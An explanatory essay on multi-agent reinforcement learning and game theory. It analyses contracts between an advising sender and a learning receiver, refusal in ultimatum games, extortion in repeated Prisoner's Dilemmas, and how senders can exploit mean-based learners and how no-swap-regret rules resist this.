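In theory, contracts could have raised the agents' combined score. At 60 degrees with a nearly blind receiver, they scored 60.4 together under signalling. Full disclosure would have earned them 73.4, because an apple is worth 1.5 points to the pair and a diamond only 0.87. A sender with a large enough share of the receiver's reward should want to disclose everything, but with contracts the total was 54.2.

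Refused offers probably explain part of the loss, and they are the simplest explanation at 0 degrees, where the sender has no reason to give bad advice. Without advice, a nearly blind receiver's score drops from 53.72 to −20.81, and so does the reward of a sender with the same goal. If refusals caused the whole shortfall at 0 degrees, the receiver turned down about 15 per cent of offers when it could see one cell and about 7 per cent when it could see five. The senders prompted these refusals by asking for large payments, which amounted to about 85 per cent of the nearly blind receiver's reward and 60 per cent of the well-sighted one's.

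Accepted offers can also reduce the total. If c is 1, the receiver ends up with nothing no matter what it does, so it has no reason to follow even perfect advice.

The larger menu is another likely cause. The sender starts by choosing at random and gradually does so less often, making roughly 800 random choices in 2,000 episodes. That is about 135 for each of six values of p, but only about 23 for each of 36 contracts. Many of these trials happen before the receiver has learned to use the advice, when a good contract can look bad.

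*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* reports a similar problem among peers. Contracts trained with an ordinary learning algorithm worked well in simple games but did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight players, where learning how to respond to each contract takes longer. The remedy was to have the players first practise under randomly drawn contracts, then keep their behaviour fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. Sreenivas and Larson's sender also starts with random offers, but the receiver keeps changing throughout, so the sender's estimates can go out of date.

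Two-phase training might therefore recover some of the lost reward, but it wouldn't make this contract as powerful as the ones between peers. Those contracts penalized particular harmful actions, such as picking apples from a sparse patch, which changed each player's incentives. A share c only reduces the receiver's reward. The receiver is still rewarded only for apples, so any increase in total reward has to come from better advice.

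### How far to trust ten runs

The contract results vary much more between runs than the signalling results. At 0 degrees with a nearly blind receiver, the sender's score had a standard deviation of 22.90 with contracts and 0.48 without. A few runs in which the agents failed to agree could cause this spread. If so, the average describes neither the good runs nor the bad ones.

Ten runs are enough to detect the largest effects. The sender's loss of 12.9 points at 90 degrees is more than four times its standard error, which measures how far an average might be off by chance. The gain of 1.1 points at 60 degrees is only about half its standard error. Small falls in the total, such as the 1.3 points at 45 degrees with a well-sighted receiver, don't mean much individually, but every change was in the same direction.

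The spreads are also uncertain. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the estimated range for the average score on two of the eight tasks was wider after 20 runs than after three, because the first three happened to agree. More runs would be most useful at 60 and 90 degrees with a nearly blind receiver, where the best strategy changes from selling honest advice to giving selfish advice away.

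### What the experiment takes for granted

The sender can already calculate the best move for itself and for the receiver in every position, so it learns only how to mix the two and what to charge. Sreenivas and Larson acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but argue that a platform can approximate it by watching how many sellers respond over time. But a platform that misjudged what its sellers wanted would sometimes give bad advice while trying to be honest, and its sellers would have less reason to pay.

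Neither agent can cheat in this setup. In practice, somebody would have to check that the sender keeps to p, which is difficult because an honest sender and a selfish one would often recommend the same action. They would also have to check that the receiver pays its full share, since it could pay less by understating its reward.

Finally, the agents don't bargain. The sender makes one offer per episode, and the receiver can't propose a lower price or ask for better advice. It can only accept or go without advice until the next episode, and a nearly blind receiver does badly without advice. This helps explain how the sender could take about 85 per cent of such a receiver's reward even when the two had identical goals.

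## When does the receiver refuse an exploitative offer?

In standard theory, a receiver accepts any offer that leaves it at least as well off as its outside option. A sender that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can therefore keep the whole surplus. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this result clearly unfair in some settings.

Sreenivas and Larson's receiver, which pays the sender a share c of its reward for advice, should therefore accept only if

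(1 − c) × V ≥ U0

where V is its reward with the advice, before paying, and U0 is its outside option. When V is positive, this means that c can be at most 1 − U0/V. A receiver with a negative outside option should accept any share, because even earning nothing is better than acting alone.

### Testing the rule on the grid

We can test this rule on the grid game at 0 degrees. Both agents want apples there, so the sender has no reason to give bad advice, and the receiver's score with free advice is a reasonable estimate of V. The sender could ask for shares only in steps of 0.2, and it should ask for the highest one the receiver would accept. For the two receivers that should accept any offer, we assume a share of 0.8 in the table, because at 1.0 they would earn nothing whatever they did.

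| Receiver | U0 | V | Highest acceptable share | Share on the menu | Receiver should keep | Receiver kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees 5 cells, simple search | 11.69 | 53.67 | 0.78 | 0.6 | 21.5 | 20.1 |
| Sees 5 cells, systematic search | 22.33 | 48.94 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 29.4 | 28.5 |
| Sees 1 cell, simple search | −20.81 | 53.72 | Any | 0.8 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Sees 1 cell, systematic search | −11.09 | 48.46 | Any | 0.8 | 9.7 | 24.9 |

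The rule works well for the receivers that see five cells. Sreenivas and Larson report that, with simple search, senders learned to ask for the same share, 0.6, when interests were reasonably close.

The receiver that sees one cell but searches systematically should have agreed to give up almost any share of its reward, yet it kept about half. It loses about 21 points per episode by refusing a share of 0.8. Sreenivas and Larson say that stronger receivers tend to reject exploitative contracts, but this doesn't explain why a receiver would reject a contract that benefits it.

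A more likely explanation is that the sender asks for less because refusals reduce its reward. At 0 degrees, a refused sender loses both its payment and the apples it wanted the receiver to collect. It earns about 87 if the receiver accepts an offer at 0.8, 78 if the receiver accepts one at 0.6, and −11 if the receiver refuses. The sender therefore does better asking for 0.6 if the receiver refuses more than about 10 per cent of offers at 0.8 and none at 0.6. A receiver that occasionally refuses high demands at random could be enough to make the sender ask for less.

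The receiver with simple search could do the same, but it loses about 32 points each time it refuses, so it should learn to stop refusing sooner. This would explain the difference between the two, though nobody has tested it.

### Where contracts left the sender worse off

The table shows how much the sender's average score changed when it could charge the receiver. Contracts lowered the sender's score in only one condition against the simple receiver, at 90 degrees with poor sight, but in six of 12 against the systematic receiver.

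| Angle | Receiver sees 1 cell | Receiver sees 5 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | +11.4 | +6.3 |
| 30° | +7.9 | −1.4 |
| 45° | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| 60° | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| 90° | −8.4 | −4.9 |
| 180° | −7.9 | +1.7 |

Several of these changes are within the noise, even with 20 runs per condition. The losses at 180 degrees with poor sight and at 90 degrees with good sight are clearer, each more than three times its standard error. At 180 degrees, the poorly sighted receiver collected about 24 apples per episode with contracts and 14 without. The sender loses a point for each of these apples, so it had probably sold the receiver some honest advice. No share below 100 per cent can make that worthwhile for the sender.

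The published scores for this receiver also seem inconsistent. At 0 degrees with poor sight, it collected slightly more apples with contracts than without, yet the agents' combined score fell from 96.9 to 84.8. A payment between the agents can't lower their combined score. The apple counts may cover only the episodes in which the receiver accepted, but Sreenivas and Larson don't say so.

### How a learner comes to refuse

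The receiver decides using a table of estimates of how well accepting and refusing each of the 36 offers have worked, rather than by calculating the highest acceptable share. It usually picks the option with the higher estimate, but experiments 5 per cent of the time. After each episode, it moves the estimate for the option it chose a tenth of the way towards the latest result.

This makes refusal slow to learn when accepting an offer is only slightly worse than refusing it. With good sight and simple search, a share of 0.8 leaves the receiver with 10.7, compared with 11.7 if it refuses. The receiver has to detect that one-point difference from an average of about 56 episodes per offer, and it is still learning to use the advice during many of them. It also learns the value of refusing separately for each offer, even though refusing always has the same result. It would probably learn faster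 with a single estimate shared across all offers.

Sreenivas and Larson describe this learner as Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9 in the main text, but as a contextual bandit in the appendix. The discount factor would normally mean that the learner also values later offers, whereas a contextual bandit considers only the current episode. The difference matters because only a receiver that values later offers can learn to refuse now to get a better price next time.

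In the letter game, where the recruiter gives the professor a share of its reward, the recruiter came to accept nearly every contract. Surprisingly, it accepted contracts with a larger share more often than those with a smaller one. Sreenivas and Larson suggest that the recruiter favoured larger shares because they passed more of the risk to the professor. If the share is 80 per cent, the recruiter keeps only a fifth of its gains but also bears a fifth of its losses.

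This can't be ordinary risk aversion, since the recruiter tries only to maximise its average reward, and multiplying every result by a fifth doesn't change whether that average is positive or negative. A better explanation is the learning algorithm, which adds a bonus to options it hasn't tried recently. Under the professor's learned policy, a recruiter that hired every recommended student would lose points in about one in three blocks of 50 students, just by bad luck. After a bad block under a cheap contract, the estimate for accepting may be so low that the bonus takes a long time to make up for it. Under an expensive contract the loss is smaller, so the recruiter tries again sooner.

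### People refuse low offers

Economists use the ultimatum game to study refusal in people. A proposer (the sender) offers a responder (the receiver) part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent and that about half of responders reject offers below 20 per cent, although in theory the proposer should offer the smallest possible amount and the responder should take it.

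Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, include data from Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. Adding up the first two rounds across all four countries gives these refusal rates:

| Share the proposer wanted to keep | Offers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 105 | 15% |
| About 60% | 57 | 19% |
| About 70% | 25 | 52% |
| About 80% or 90% | 26 | 62% |

Each person played ten rounds, always against someone new. By the last round, the most common demand in Slovenia and the United States was still half, and in Israel it had risen only to 60 per cent.

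People settle for very unequal results in other games. In one that Roth and Erev also discuss, two players decide in turn how much to contribute to a shared project, and only the larger contribution counts. First movers quickly learned to contribute nothing. The second player most often paid for the project alone, earning $0.42 while the first earned $3.70. The first player risks little by contributing nothing, because paying would have earned them at most $0.42. But a proposer in the ultimatum game who makes an extreme demand risks losing about half the money. Refusal is therefore a much stronger threat when the other side could have made a moderate offer and still done well.

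### Simple learners refuse too

Roth and Erev show that refusals can persist even when players have no sense of fairness. In their model, the proposer demands between 1 and 9 units out of 10, and the responder chooses the highest demand it will accept. Each player has a number for each strategy and picks a strategy with probability proportional to its number. After each round, the player adds its payoff to the number for the strategy it used.

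Suppose the proposer demands 9. If the responder accepts, it earns 1, which makes it only slightly more likely to accept such a demand again. If it refuses, the proposer earns nothing, while an accepted demand of 6 would have earned it 6. Proposers therefore learn to stop making high demands much faster than responders learn to accept them. Once high demands are rare, responders have few chances to learn.

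Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds from random starting points. In a version where strategies die out once they become rare enough, 9 was the most common demand in only five runs. When players instead kept experimenting and gradually forgot old payoffs, the most common demand was 8 or 9 in 92 runs, and it reached 9 in five runs that continued for a million rounds. But all versions behaved similarly for roughly the first thousand rounds, and those early rounds matched the human data well. Refusing can therefore give a learner long but temporary protection.

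Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, reached a similar result with large populations of proposers and responders. The share x of a population that uses a strategy changes at the rate

x × (the strategy's payoff − the population's average payoff)

The players divide 40 units, and at any time some of them are making mistakes. When responders made mistakes at least as often as proposers, the usual offer settled at 7 to 9 units, or about 20 per cent. When proposers made ten times as many mistakes as responders, it fell to 2 or 3 units, and with larger differences it fell to 1. It fell because proposers made low offers by mistake often enough for responders to learn to accept them.

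Gale and colleagues expect responders to make more mistakes, because they lose almost nothing by wrongly refusing a tiny offer. When they let mistakes become more common as the stakes fell, the offer settled at 9 in all 16 versions they report for evenly mixed starting populations. They warn against reading much into the exact figure, which depends on the kind of mistakes responders make.

### Is a reputation for refusing worth the cost?

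Gale and colleagues suggest that people refuse out of a habit from everyday life, where refusing can build a reputation for toughness. Whether that reputation is worth building depends on how much reward the receiver loses with each refusal and how long the better offers last. The table gives estimates of both for the grid game at 0 degrees, using the shares that the rule predicts. It assumes that the receiver refuses several offers in a row, after which the sender permanently lowers its share by 0.2. The last column shows the most refusals that would be worthwhile with a discount factor of 0.9.

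| Receiver | Share asked | Cost of each refusal | Gain per episode afterwards | Refusals worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees 5 cells, systematic search | 0.4 | 7.0 | 9.8 | Up to 8 |
| Sees 5 cells, simple search | 0.6 | 9.8 | 10.7 | Up to 7 |
| Sees 1 cell, systematic search | 0.8 | 20.8 | 9.7 | Up to 3 |
| Sees 1 cell, simple search | 0.8 | 31.6 | 10.7 | Up to 2 |

A good outside option therefore helps the receiver in two ways: it lowers the maximum price the receiver should accept, and it reduces what the receiver loses by holding out for a still lower one. The receivers that would gain the most from the advice also lose the most by refusing it, so they are the least able to hold out.

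The benefit of refusing also depends on meeting the same sender again. If a platform sets one price for thousands of sellers, a seller that refuses bears the whole loss but barely affects the price. Refusals must also depend on the price, since a receiver that refuses all offers equally often gives the sender no reason to ask for less.

Some evidence suggests that learners can discover the value of refusing. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learners play the ultimatum game, each learning both roles. Fair offers became common when the agents valued both past experience and future rewards. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* explains that responders who care about the future have a reason to give up a low offer and pursue a higher one. The result may not carry over to Sreenivas and Larson's receiver, which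 never makes offers.

Slow learning can have the same effect as a reputation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with each other, without payments. If they all learned at the same speed, they ended up defecting. If their speeds varied enough, they ended up cooperating and forgiving some defections. The slow learners were still rewarding cooperation after the others had become unforgiving, so it became worthwhile for the others to cooperate again. The parallel is loose, because nobody makes or refuses offers in this game, but a receiver that is slow to stop refusing could likewise give a sender time to lower its price.

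### Building fairness into the reward

A designer could also make an agent refuse unfair offers by changing its reward. The usual model comes from research on people. Fehr and Schmidt proposed that people dislike earning less than others, so a responder subtracts a penalty:

value of an offer = own reward − k × (how much more the other side earns)

In the ultimatum game, a responder with k = 0.5 refuses any offer below a quarter of the money.

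A dislike of inequality doesn't fully explain why people refuse low offers. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) describes people who refuse low offers but give nothing when they can divide the money as they like, which someone who simply disliked inequality wouldn't do. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) finds that people avoid making offers they would refuse themselves, which suggests that they follow a moral standard. *Ultimatum game* (2023) instead explains refusals through regret.

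A designer doesn't need the right theory of human behaviour, only a rule that works. In the grid game at 0 degrees, the sender ends up with (1 + c) × V and the receiver with (1 − c) × V, while both earn U0 if the receiver refuses. With the penalty, the highest acceptable share becomes

(1 − U0/V) / (1 + 2k)

With k = 0.5, this halves the limit for the well-sighted receiver with simple search, from 0.78 to 0.39. If the sender learned to ask for 0.2, the receiver would keep about 43 points instead of 21. The poorly sighted receiver with simple search would now also have a limit, at 0.69.

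Refusing is risky because the sender might not adapt. If it kept asking the well-sighted receiver for 0.4, the receiver would refuse and earn 11.7 instead of the 32.2 it could have kept by accepting. The rule also requires the receiver to know what the sender earns, which the sender could understate. At 180 degrees the penalty would have no effect, because the sender earns less than the receiver even with the payment.

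### Extorting a learner that only adapts

A sender can claim an unfair share without a contract. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a fixed relationship between its own score and its opponent's, without any payments between them. A player that uses this to extort its opponent acts as the sender, although it also chooses actions in the game, and the opponent is the receiver.

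With the payoffs used earlier, both players earn −2 per round if they always defect and −1 if they always cooperate. Suppose the extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 30% |
| Only the receiver cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

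With these numbers, the extortioner's long-run gain over −2 is always exactly three times the receiver's. If the receiver always defects, both earn −2. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in five rounds out of seven, so the receiver averages −1.57 and the extortioner −0.71. A receiver that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will learn to cooperate, which gives the extortioner three quarters of their combined gain.

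Press and Dyson conclude that only a player with a theory of its opponent's mind can do better against an extortioner. Such a player would realise that the extortioner may also change its strategy, and could refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, which turns the repeated game into an ultimatum game.

Artificial agents can learn to extort without being shown how. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this happening with agents trained using M-FOS, a method for influencing opponents that are still learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that an agent can be vulnerable to extortion even after its training has finished. They trained an agent against a wide range of fixed strategies, so that it learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a 100-round game and adapt to it. They then froze this agent and trained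 a new one against it, and the new agent learned to push the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms.

When Weis and colleagues trained two of these extortioners against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both did. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also ended up cooperating. But when the experimenters told these agents at the start of each game whom they were facing, the agents no longer had to adapt during play and ended up defecting. In these experiments, adapting during play made cooperation possible, but it also exposed agents to extortion.

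## Can a sender exploit the way the receiver learns?

Many learners choose actions by how much reward each has earned so far. A sender that knows this can pay well at first and then stop, and the receiver will keep working unpaid for a while because its early rewards were high. How long this lasts depends on the learning rule, and the terms regret, swap regret and mean-based learning describe how these rules differ.

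Suppose a courier works in one of three districts each day for ten days.

| District | Pay per day, days 1–5 | Pay per day, days 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Suburbs | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Airport | 0 | 3 | 15 |

A courier who spends five days in the centre and then five in the suburbs earns 35. Regret compares this with the best single district:

regret = best total from one action throughout − what the learner earned

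The courier would have earned 30 by working in the suburbs every day, so its regret is −5, and by this measure it did well. Swap regret is the most the courier could have gained by replacing each district it chose with the best substitute for that district. No district would have paid more than the centre on days 1 to 5, but the airport would have paid 1 more on each day the courier spent in the suburbs, so swap regret is 5.

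A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks to zero or below over time, whatever the other side does. A no-swap-regret learner meets the stricter condition that its average swap regret also shrinks to zero or below. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two actions, because replacing one action with the other means playing a single action throughout. With three or more actions, a learner can have no regret but still have high swap regret.

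A mean-based learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned in every round so far. If an action's total trails the highest total by more than γT, where T is the number of rounds, the learner plays that action with probability at most γ, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. A courier who always chose the district with the highest total would stay in the centre for three unpaid days, until the suburbs' total overtook the centre's, and would never move to the airport, even though it had paid best since day 6.

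### Paying first and then stopping

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows how a sender can exploit this delay. In the paper's example, each success is worth 1, and the sender pays the receiver a share of that value but can't see the receiver's effort.

| Receiver's action | Cost to receiver | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
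| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

Giving the receiver a share of 1/3 makes some effort just worthwhile, and the sender keeps 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 per round. Giving it a share of 2/3 makes full effort just worthwhile, and the sender still keeps 1/3 per round. No fixed contract earns the sender more.

Now suppose the sender pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the game and nothing after that. The table shows a mean-based receiver's running totals over 120 rounds. The totals leave out the tiny amount above 2/3 that puts full effort ahead in the first half.

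| After round | No effort | Some effort | Full effort | What the receiver does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Full effort |
| 60 (payments stop) | 0 | 10 | 10 | Some effort, almost at once |
| 75 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | Some effort |
| 90 | 0 | 5 | −5 | Some effort |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | −20 | The game ends |

Each unpaid round reduces the total for full effort by 1/2 but the total for some effort by only 1/6. The receiver drops to some effort and continues for 60 rounds because that action's total is still above zero. It loses 1/6 per round, which cancels the 10 points it earned in the first half. The sender earns 60 × 1/3 = 20 while it pays and 60 × 1/2 = 30 afterwards, an average of 5/12 per round, which is a quarter more than under the best fixed contract.

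The receiver ends with no regret, since no single action would have earned it more than zero. Its swap regret is 10, because it could have saved that much by making no effort whenever it made some effort.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that, over a long game, no other sequence of linear contracts earns the sender more against mean-based learners in general. The receiver in effect responds to the average share offered so far. In the example, this average is 2/3 until round 60 and then falls, reaching 1/3 at round 120, the lowest level at which some effort still looks worthwhile to the receiver. If the sender spread the same payments more evenly, the average would be lower early on and the receiver would drop to a lower level of effort sooner, so the sender should pay early and then stop completely.

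This also makes the best plan easy to compute. The average share should start at one of the values where the receiver switches between actions and end at the same value or a lower one, so a computer only has to try every such pair of values. The result extends to contracts with a separate payment for each outcome, as long as the sender only changes the payments by scaling them all by the same factor. A sender that can change the payments independently can sometimes do better than any free fall, and Guruganesh and colleagues leave open how to find its best plan.

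### When both sides gain

In the example above, the receiver is worse off than under a fixed share of 2/3, which would have earned it 1/6 per round. But a free fall can also help the receiver, as a second example shows. (The figures are direct calculations, not results from the paper.)

| Receiver's action | Cost to receiver | Average value to sender |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort | 0 | 1 |
| Medium effort | 0.6 | 2 |
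| High effort | 2.2 | 4 |

The sender's best fixed contract pays the receiver nothing. The receiver then makes the minimum effort, so the sender earns 1 per round and the receiver earns 0. The sender would have to offer a share of 0.6 to get medium effort or 0.8 to get high effort, and in either case would earn only 0.8 per round.

Against a mean-based receiver, the sender can pay a share of just over 0.8 for three quarters of the game and then nothing. The receiver puts in high effort while it is paid and medium effort afterwards. The sender averages 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.1, and the receiver averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.6. The unpaid work at the end makes it worthwhile for the sender to pay for high effort earlier. A no-swap-regret receiver wouldn't do the unpaid work, so the sender would have no reason to pay, and the receiver would earn nothing.

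Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such gains can increase with the number of actions, *n*. In one family of games, the total reward is higher than under the best fixed contract by a factor proportional to *n*, and the receiver's reward is higher by a factor proportional to log *n*. Small changes to the costs and values don't remove these gains.

### When the sender doesn't know when play will end

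A free fall requires the sender to know how long the game will last. If the 120-round game continued, the receiver would soon stop making any effort. The sender could prevent this by paying a share of just over 1/3 from then on, but it would then earn only 1/3 per round, as under the best fixed contract. After 1,200 rounds its total would be 410, compared with 400 under the fixed contract, so its gain would have fallen from 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

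The sender could also prepare a second free fall. To bring the average share back up to 2/3, it would have to give the receiver everything it earned in rounds 121 to 240. The sender would then average 0.35 per round if play continued to round 480, but only 0.21 if play stopped at round 240.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the sender knows only that the game will last between T₀ and kT₀ rounds. No matter how small a percentage gain over the best fixed contract the sender aims for, no plan can guarantee it for every possible length if k is large enough. But for any given k, some small gain is still possible in games where free falls help. An employer with a worker on a six-month contract can therefore use this strategy more easily than a platform whose sellers may stay for a month or ten years.

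### How much can a sender gain from a learner?

*Persuading a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) gives general bounds on the sender's average reward in both signalling and contracts. The bounds are relative to the sender's Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing first against a receiver that responds perfectly.

| Receiver | Sender's average reward over T rounds |
|---|---|
| No-regret | At least the Stackelberg value minus a term of order √(regret/T) |
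| No-swap-regret | At most the Stackelberg value plus a term of order (swap regret)/T |
| Mean-based | Sometimes well above the Stackelberg value |

The sender can reach the lower bound by using the same policy in every round, knowing only a limit on the receiver's regret. The upper bound holds even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm and keeps changing its own policy. In signalling, the receiver must have low regret for each message separately. The bounds also assume that every state is possible and that each of the receiver's actions is sometimes its best choice.

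The sender can do all of this without committing. In a single round of cheap talk, the professor earned nothing because the recruiter expected every student to get the same praise. A recruiter who learns relies on the professor's record instead. If the professor recommends all the strong students and slightly fewer than half the weak ones in every round, the recruiter learns to hire on a recommendation, and the professor earns nearly the 2/3 he would have earned with commitment.

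The letter game also shows why one bound has a square root and the other doesn't. Suppose the recruiter's average regret is δ per student. By never hiring anyone it would have earned zero, so its average reward is at least −δ. With L = 1, this means that it can hire more weak students than strong ones only by a margin of δ per student in the class. At most a third of students are strong, so the professor earns at most

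2/3 + δ

whatever letters the professor sends. Low regret is enough here, without low swap regret, because the recruiter has only two actions.

In the other direction, the recruiter can hurt the professor a lot at little cost to itself. If the professor recommends exactly half the weak students, the recruiter loses nothing by rejecting every recommendation. The professor can prevent this by recommending fewer weak students, so that hiring on recommendation earns the recruiter an average of g per student in the class. The professor then recommends a fraction 2/3 − g of all students. With regret of δ, the recruiter can reject at most a fraction δ/g of these, so the professor earns at least

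(2/3 − g) × (1 − δ/g)

A larger g gives up more hires in advance but makes rejections costlier. The best compromise is g = √(2δ/3), which guarantees the professor

2/3 − 2√(2δ/3) + δ

With average regret of 0.01, the professor should recommend about 38 per cent of the weak students and is guaranteed a payoff of 0.51. With regret of 0.0001, the professor should recommend 49 per cent and is guaranteed 0.65. Reducing regret by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the professor's loss only by a factor of about 10. Lin and Chen show that the loss scales with the square root of regret because some receivers randomise and so occasionally make large mistakes. If the receiver's choice after each message is always within δ of the best, the sender's loss is proportional to δ.

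The upper bound for no-swap-regret receivers comes from treating each combination of a message and the action the receiver chose as a single message from an imaginary sender with a fixed policy. Low swap regret means that, on average over the rounds with each combination, the receiver could hardly have done better with another action. The whole history therefore looks like a receiver obeying a fixed policy almost perfectly, and no fixed policy earns the sender more than the Stackelberg value. This argument fails for a mean-based receiver in the free fall because some effort was a bad choice on average over the rounds in which the receiver chose it.

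### Switching the code

A sender can exploit a mean-based receiver without paying it anything. In Lin and Chen's example, there are two equally likely states, A and B, and the receiver chooses among three actions. Each cell gives the sender's reward first.

| | Action L | Action M | Action R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0, 0.05 | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| State B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The published table gives the sender −2 for action M in state A, but the proof counts it as 0, and with −2 the sender would gain nothing. The receiver's 0.05 stands for any small positive number.)

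The sender gains only when the receiver chooses R in state B. But a receiver that responds perfectly chooses M whenever B is more likely than A, so committed signalling earns the sender nothing.

Against a mean-based receiver, the sender reports the state truthfully for the first half of the game, using message 1 for A and message 2 for B. Halfway through, it swaps the two messages. Over 400 rounds, the receiver's running totals are about:

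| | After message 1: L, M, R | After message 2: L, M, R |
|---|---|---|
| Round 200 | 5, −100, 0 | −100, 100, 0 |
| Round 400 | −95, 0, 0 | −95, 0, 0 |

In the second half, message 1 means B, so the receiver should respond with M. But M's total after message 1 fell so low in the first half that it stays negative until the end. L loses its small lead after about five more uses of message 1, and the receiver then chooses R about 95 times, which gives the sender 2 each time. After message 2, the receiver keeps choosing M, which does not lower the sender's total. The sender averages about 0.48 per round, and this approaches 1/2 as the receiver's small reward for L shrinks.

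As in the free fall, the receiver ends with no regret, even when we compute regret separately for each message, but it has a lot of swap regret. It would have earned about 95 more if it had played M every time it played R after message 1.

A sender can exploit some simple learners even when the receiver has only two actions. In an example from *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, the receiver tries to guess which of two equally likely states has occurred, and the sender wants it to guess wrong. The receiver counts how often each state has followed each message, guesses the more frequent state for the current message, and breaks ties at random. With a fixed policy, the sender can do no better than say nothing and earn 1/2.

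The sender wins 5/8 of the rounds by using one message only for states that alternate between good and bad, starting with good. After each good state, the receiver has seen one more good state than bad with that message, so it guesses "good", but the next state is bad. After each bad state, the counts are equal and the receiver guesses at random. The sender therefore wins three quarters of the rounds with this message, which make up half of all rounds, and half of the others.

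The receiver is right in only a quarter of the rounds with the alternating message, although it could have been right in half of them by always making the same guess. This learner has large ordinary regret, so the limit that protects the recruiter doesn't apply to it.

### Receivers with private information

Lin and Chen's upper bound assumes that the sender knows everything relevant about the receiver. They note that it fails when the receiver has private information, as earlier research on repeated leader-follower games showed. In those games, the sender may earn more than its Stackelberg value even against a no-swap-regret receiver.

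Auctions are an important case in which the receiver pays the sender. The buyer knows how much an item is worth to it but the seller doesn't, so a seller who sets a fixed price usually has to leave some of the gain to buyers who value the item highly. But Braverman and colleagues proved in 2018 that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract the whole surplus, leaving the buyer with no net gain on average.

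Guruganesh and colleagues call the auction that does this impractical, because it alternates between ordinary second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, and rounds with huge charges. Free falls are much simpler, and they usually divide the total reward between the two agents, although the receiver's share was zero in the first example.

### Learning rules that resist manipulation

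A learning rule is non-manipulable if a sender can't benefit from exploiting how the receiver learns. For a single sender and a single learner without private information, *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes the no-swap-regret rules as exactly those that are both no-regret and non-manipulable. A no-regret rule that allows significant swap regret can therefore be exploited in at least some games.

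This protection slows learning moderately. In the bounds that Lin and Chen cite, a receiver with *n* actions needs about *n* times as many rounds to guarantee a given level of average swap regret as to guarantee the same level of average ordinary regret. With ten actions, a guarantee that takes 1,000 rounds for ordinary regret would take about 10,000 for swap regret.

Protecting several learners is much harder than protecting one. Collina and colleagues design rules that give each learner low swap regret and also protect the group when all its members use them. But they prove that no fast method can do both in every game unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Fast rules for low swap regret already exist for individual learners, so low swap regret for each member isn't enough to protect the group. A sender that steers many receivers at once with small payments could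 therefore exploit them jointly even if it couldn't exploit any of them alone.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) considers a different problem, which arises when agents have limited money to spend, as bidders in advertising auctions do. Without budgets, a learner can achieve low swap regret by making calibrated forecasts of the other side's behaviour and responding to them as well as possible. (Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.) Low swap regret both prevents manipulation and ensures good earnings. With budgets, calibration still prevents manipulation but no longer guarantees low regret, so the learner needs a separate method for that.

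Protection against manipulation may be easier to get in auctions. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, with a single learning bidder. It reports that any no-regret algorithm resists manipulation if the bidder describes its strategy in terms of quantiles and learns from gradients.

The same paper cites a 2025 proof that finding a nearly optimal manipulation of multiplicative weights, a common mean-based algorithm, is NP-hard. That shouldn't reassure a receiver much, because the best free fall is easy to compute and a sender can profit from a manipulation that is far from optimal.

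### Which learners have these guarantees?

Guruganesh and colleagues name three standard mean-based algorithms. Multiplicative weights makes an action exponentially more likely as its total reward grows. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to the totals and picks the action with the highest result. EXP3 adapts multiplicative weights to learners that see only the reward of the action they took. All three are no-regret but not no-swap-regret, so a sender facing them is guaranteed nearly its Stackelberg value and may be able to earn more.

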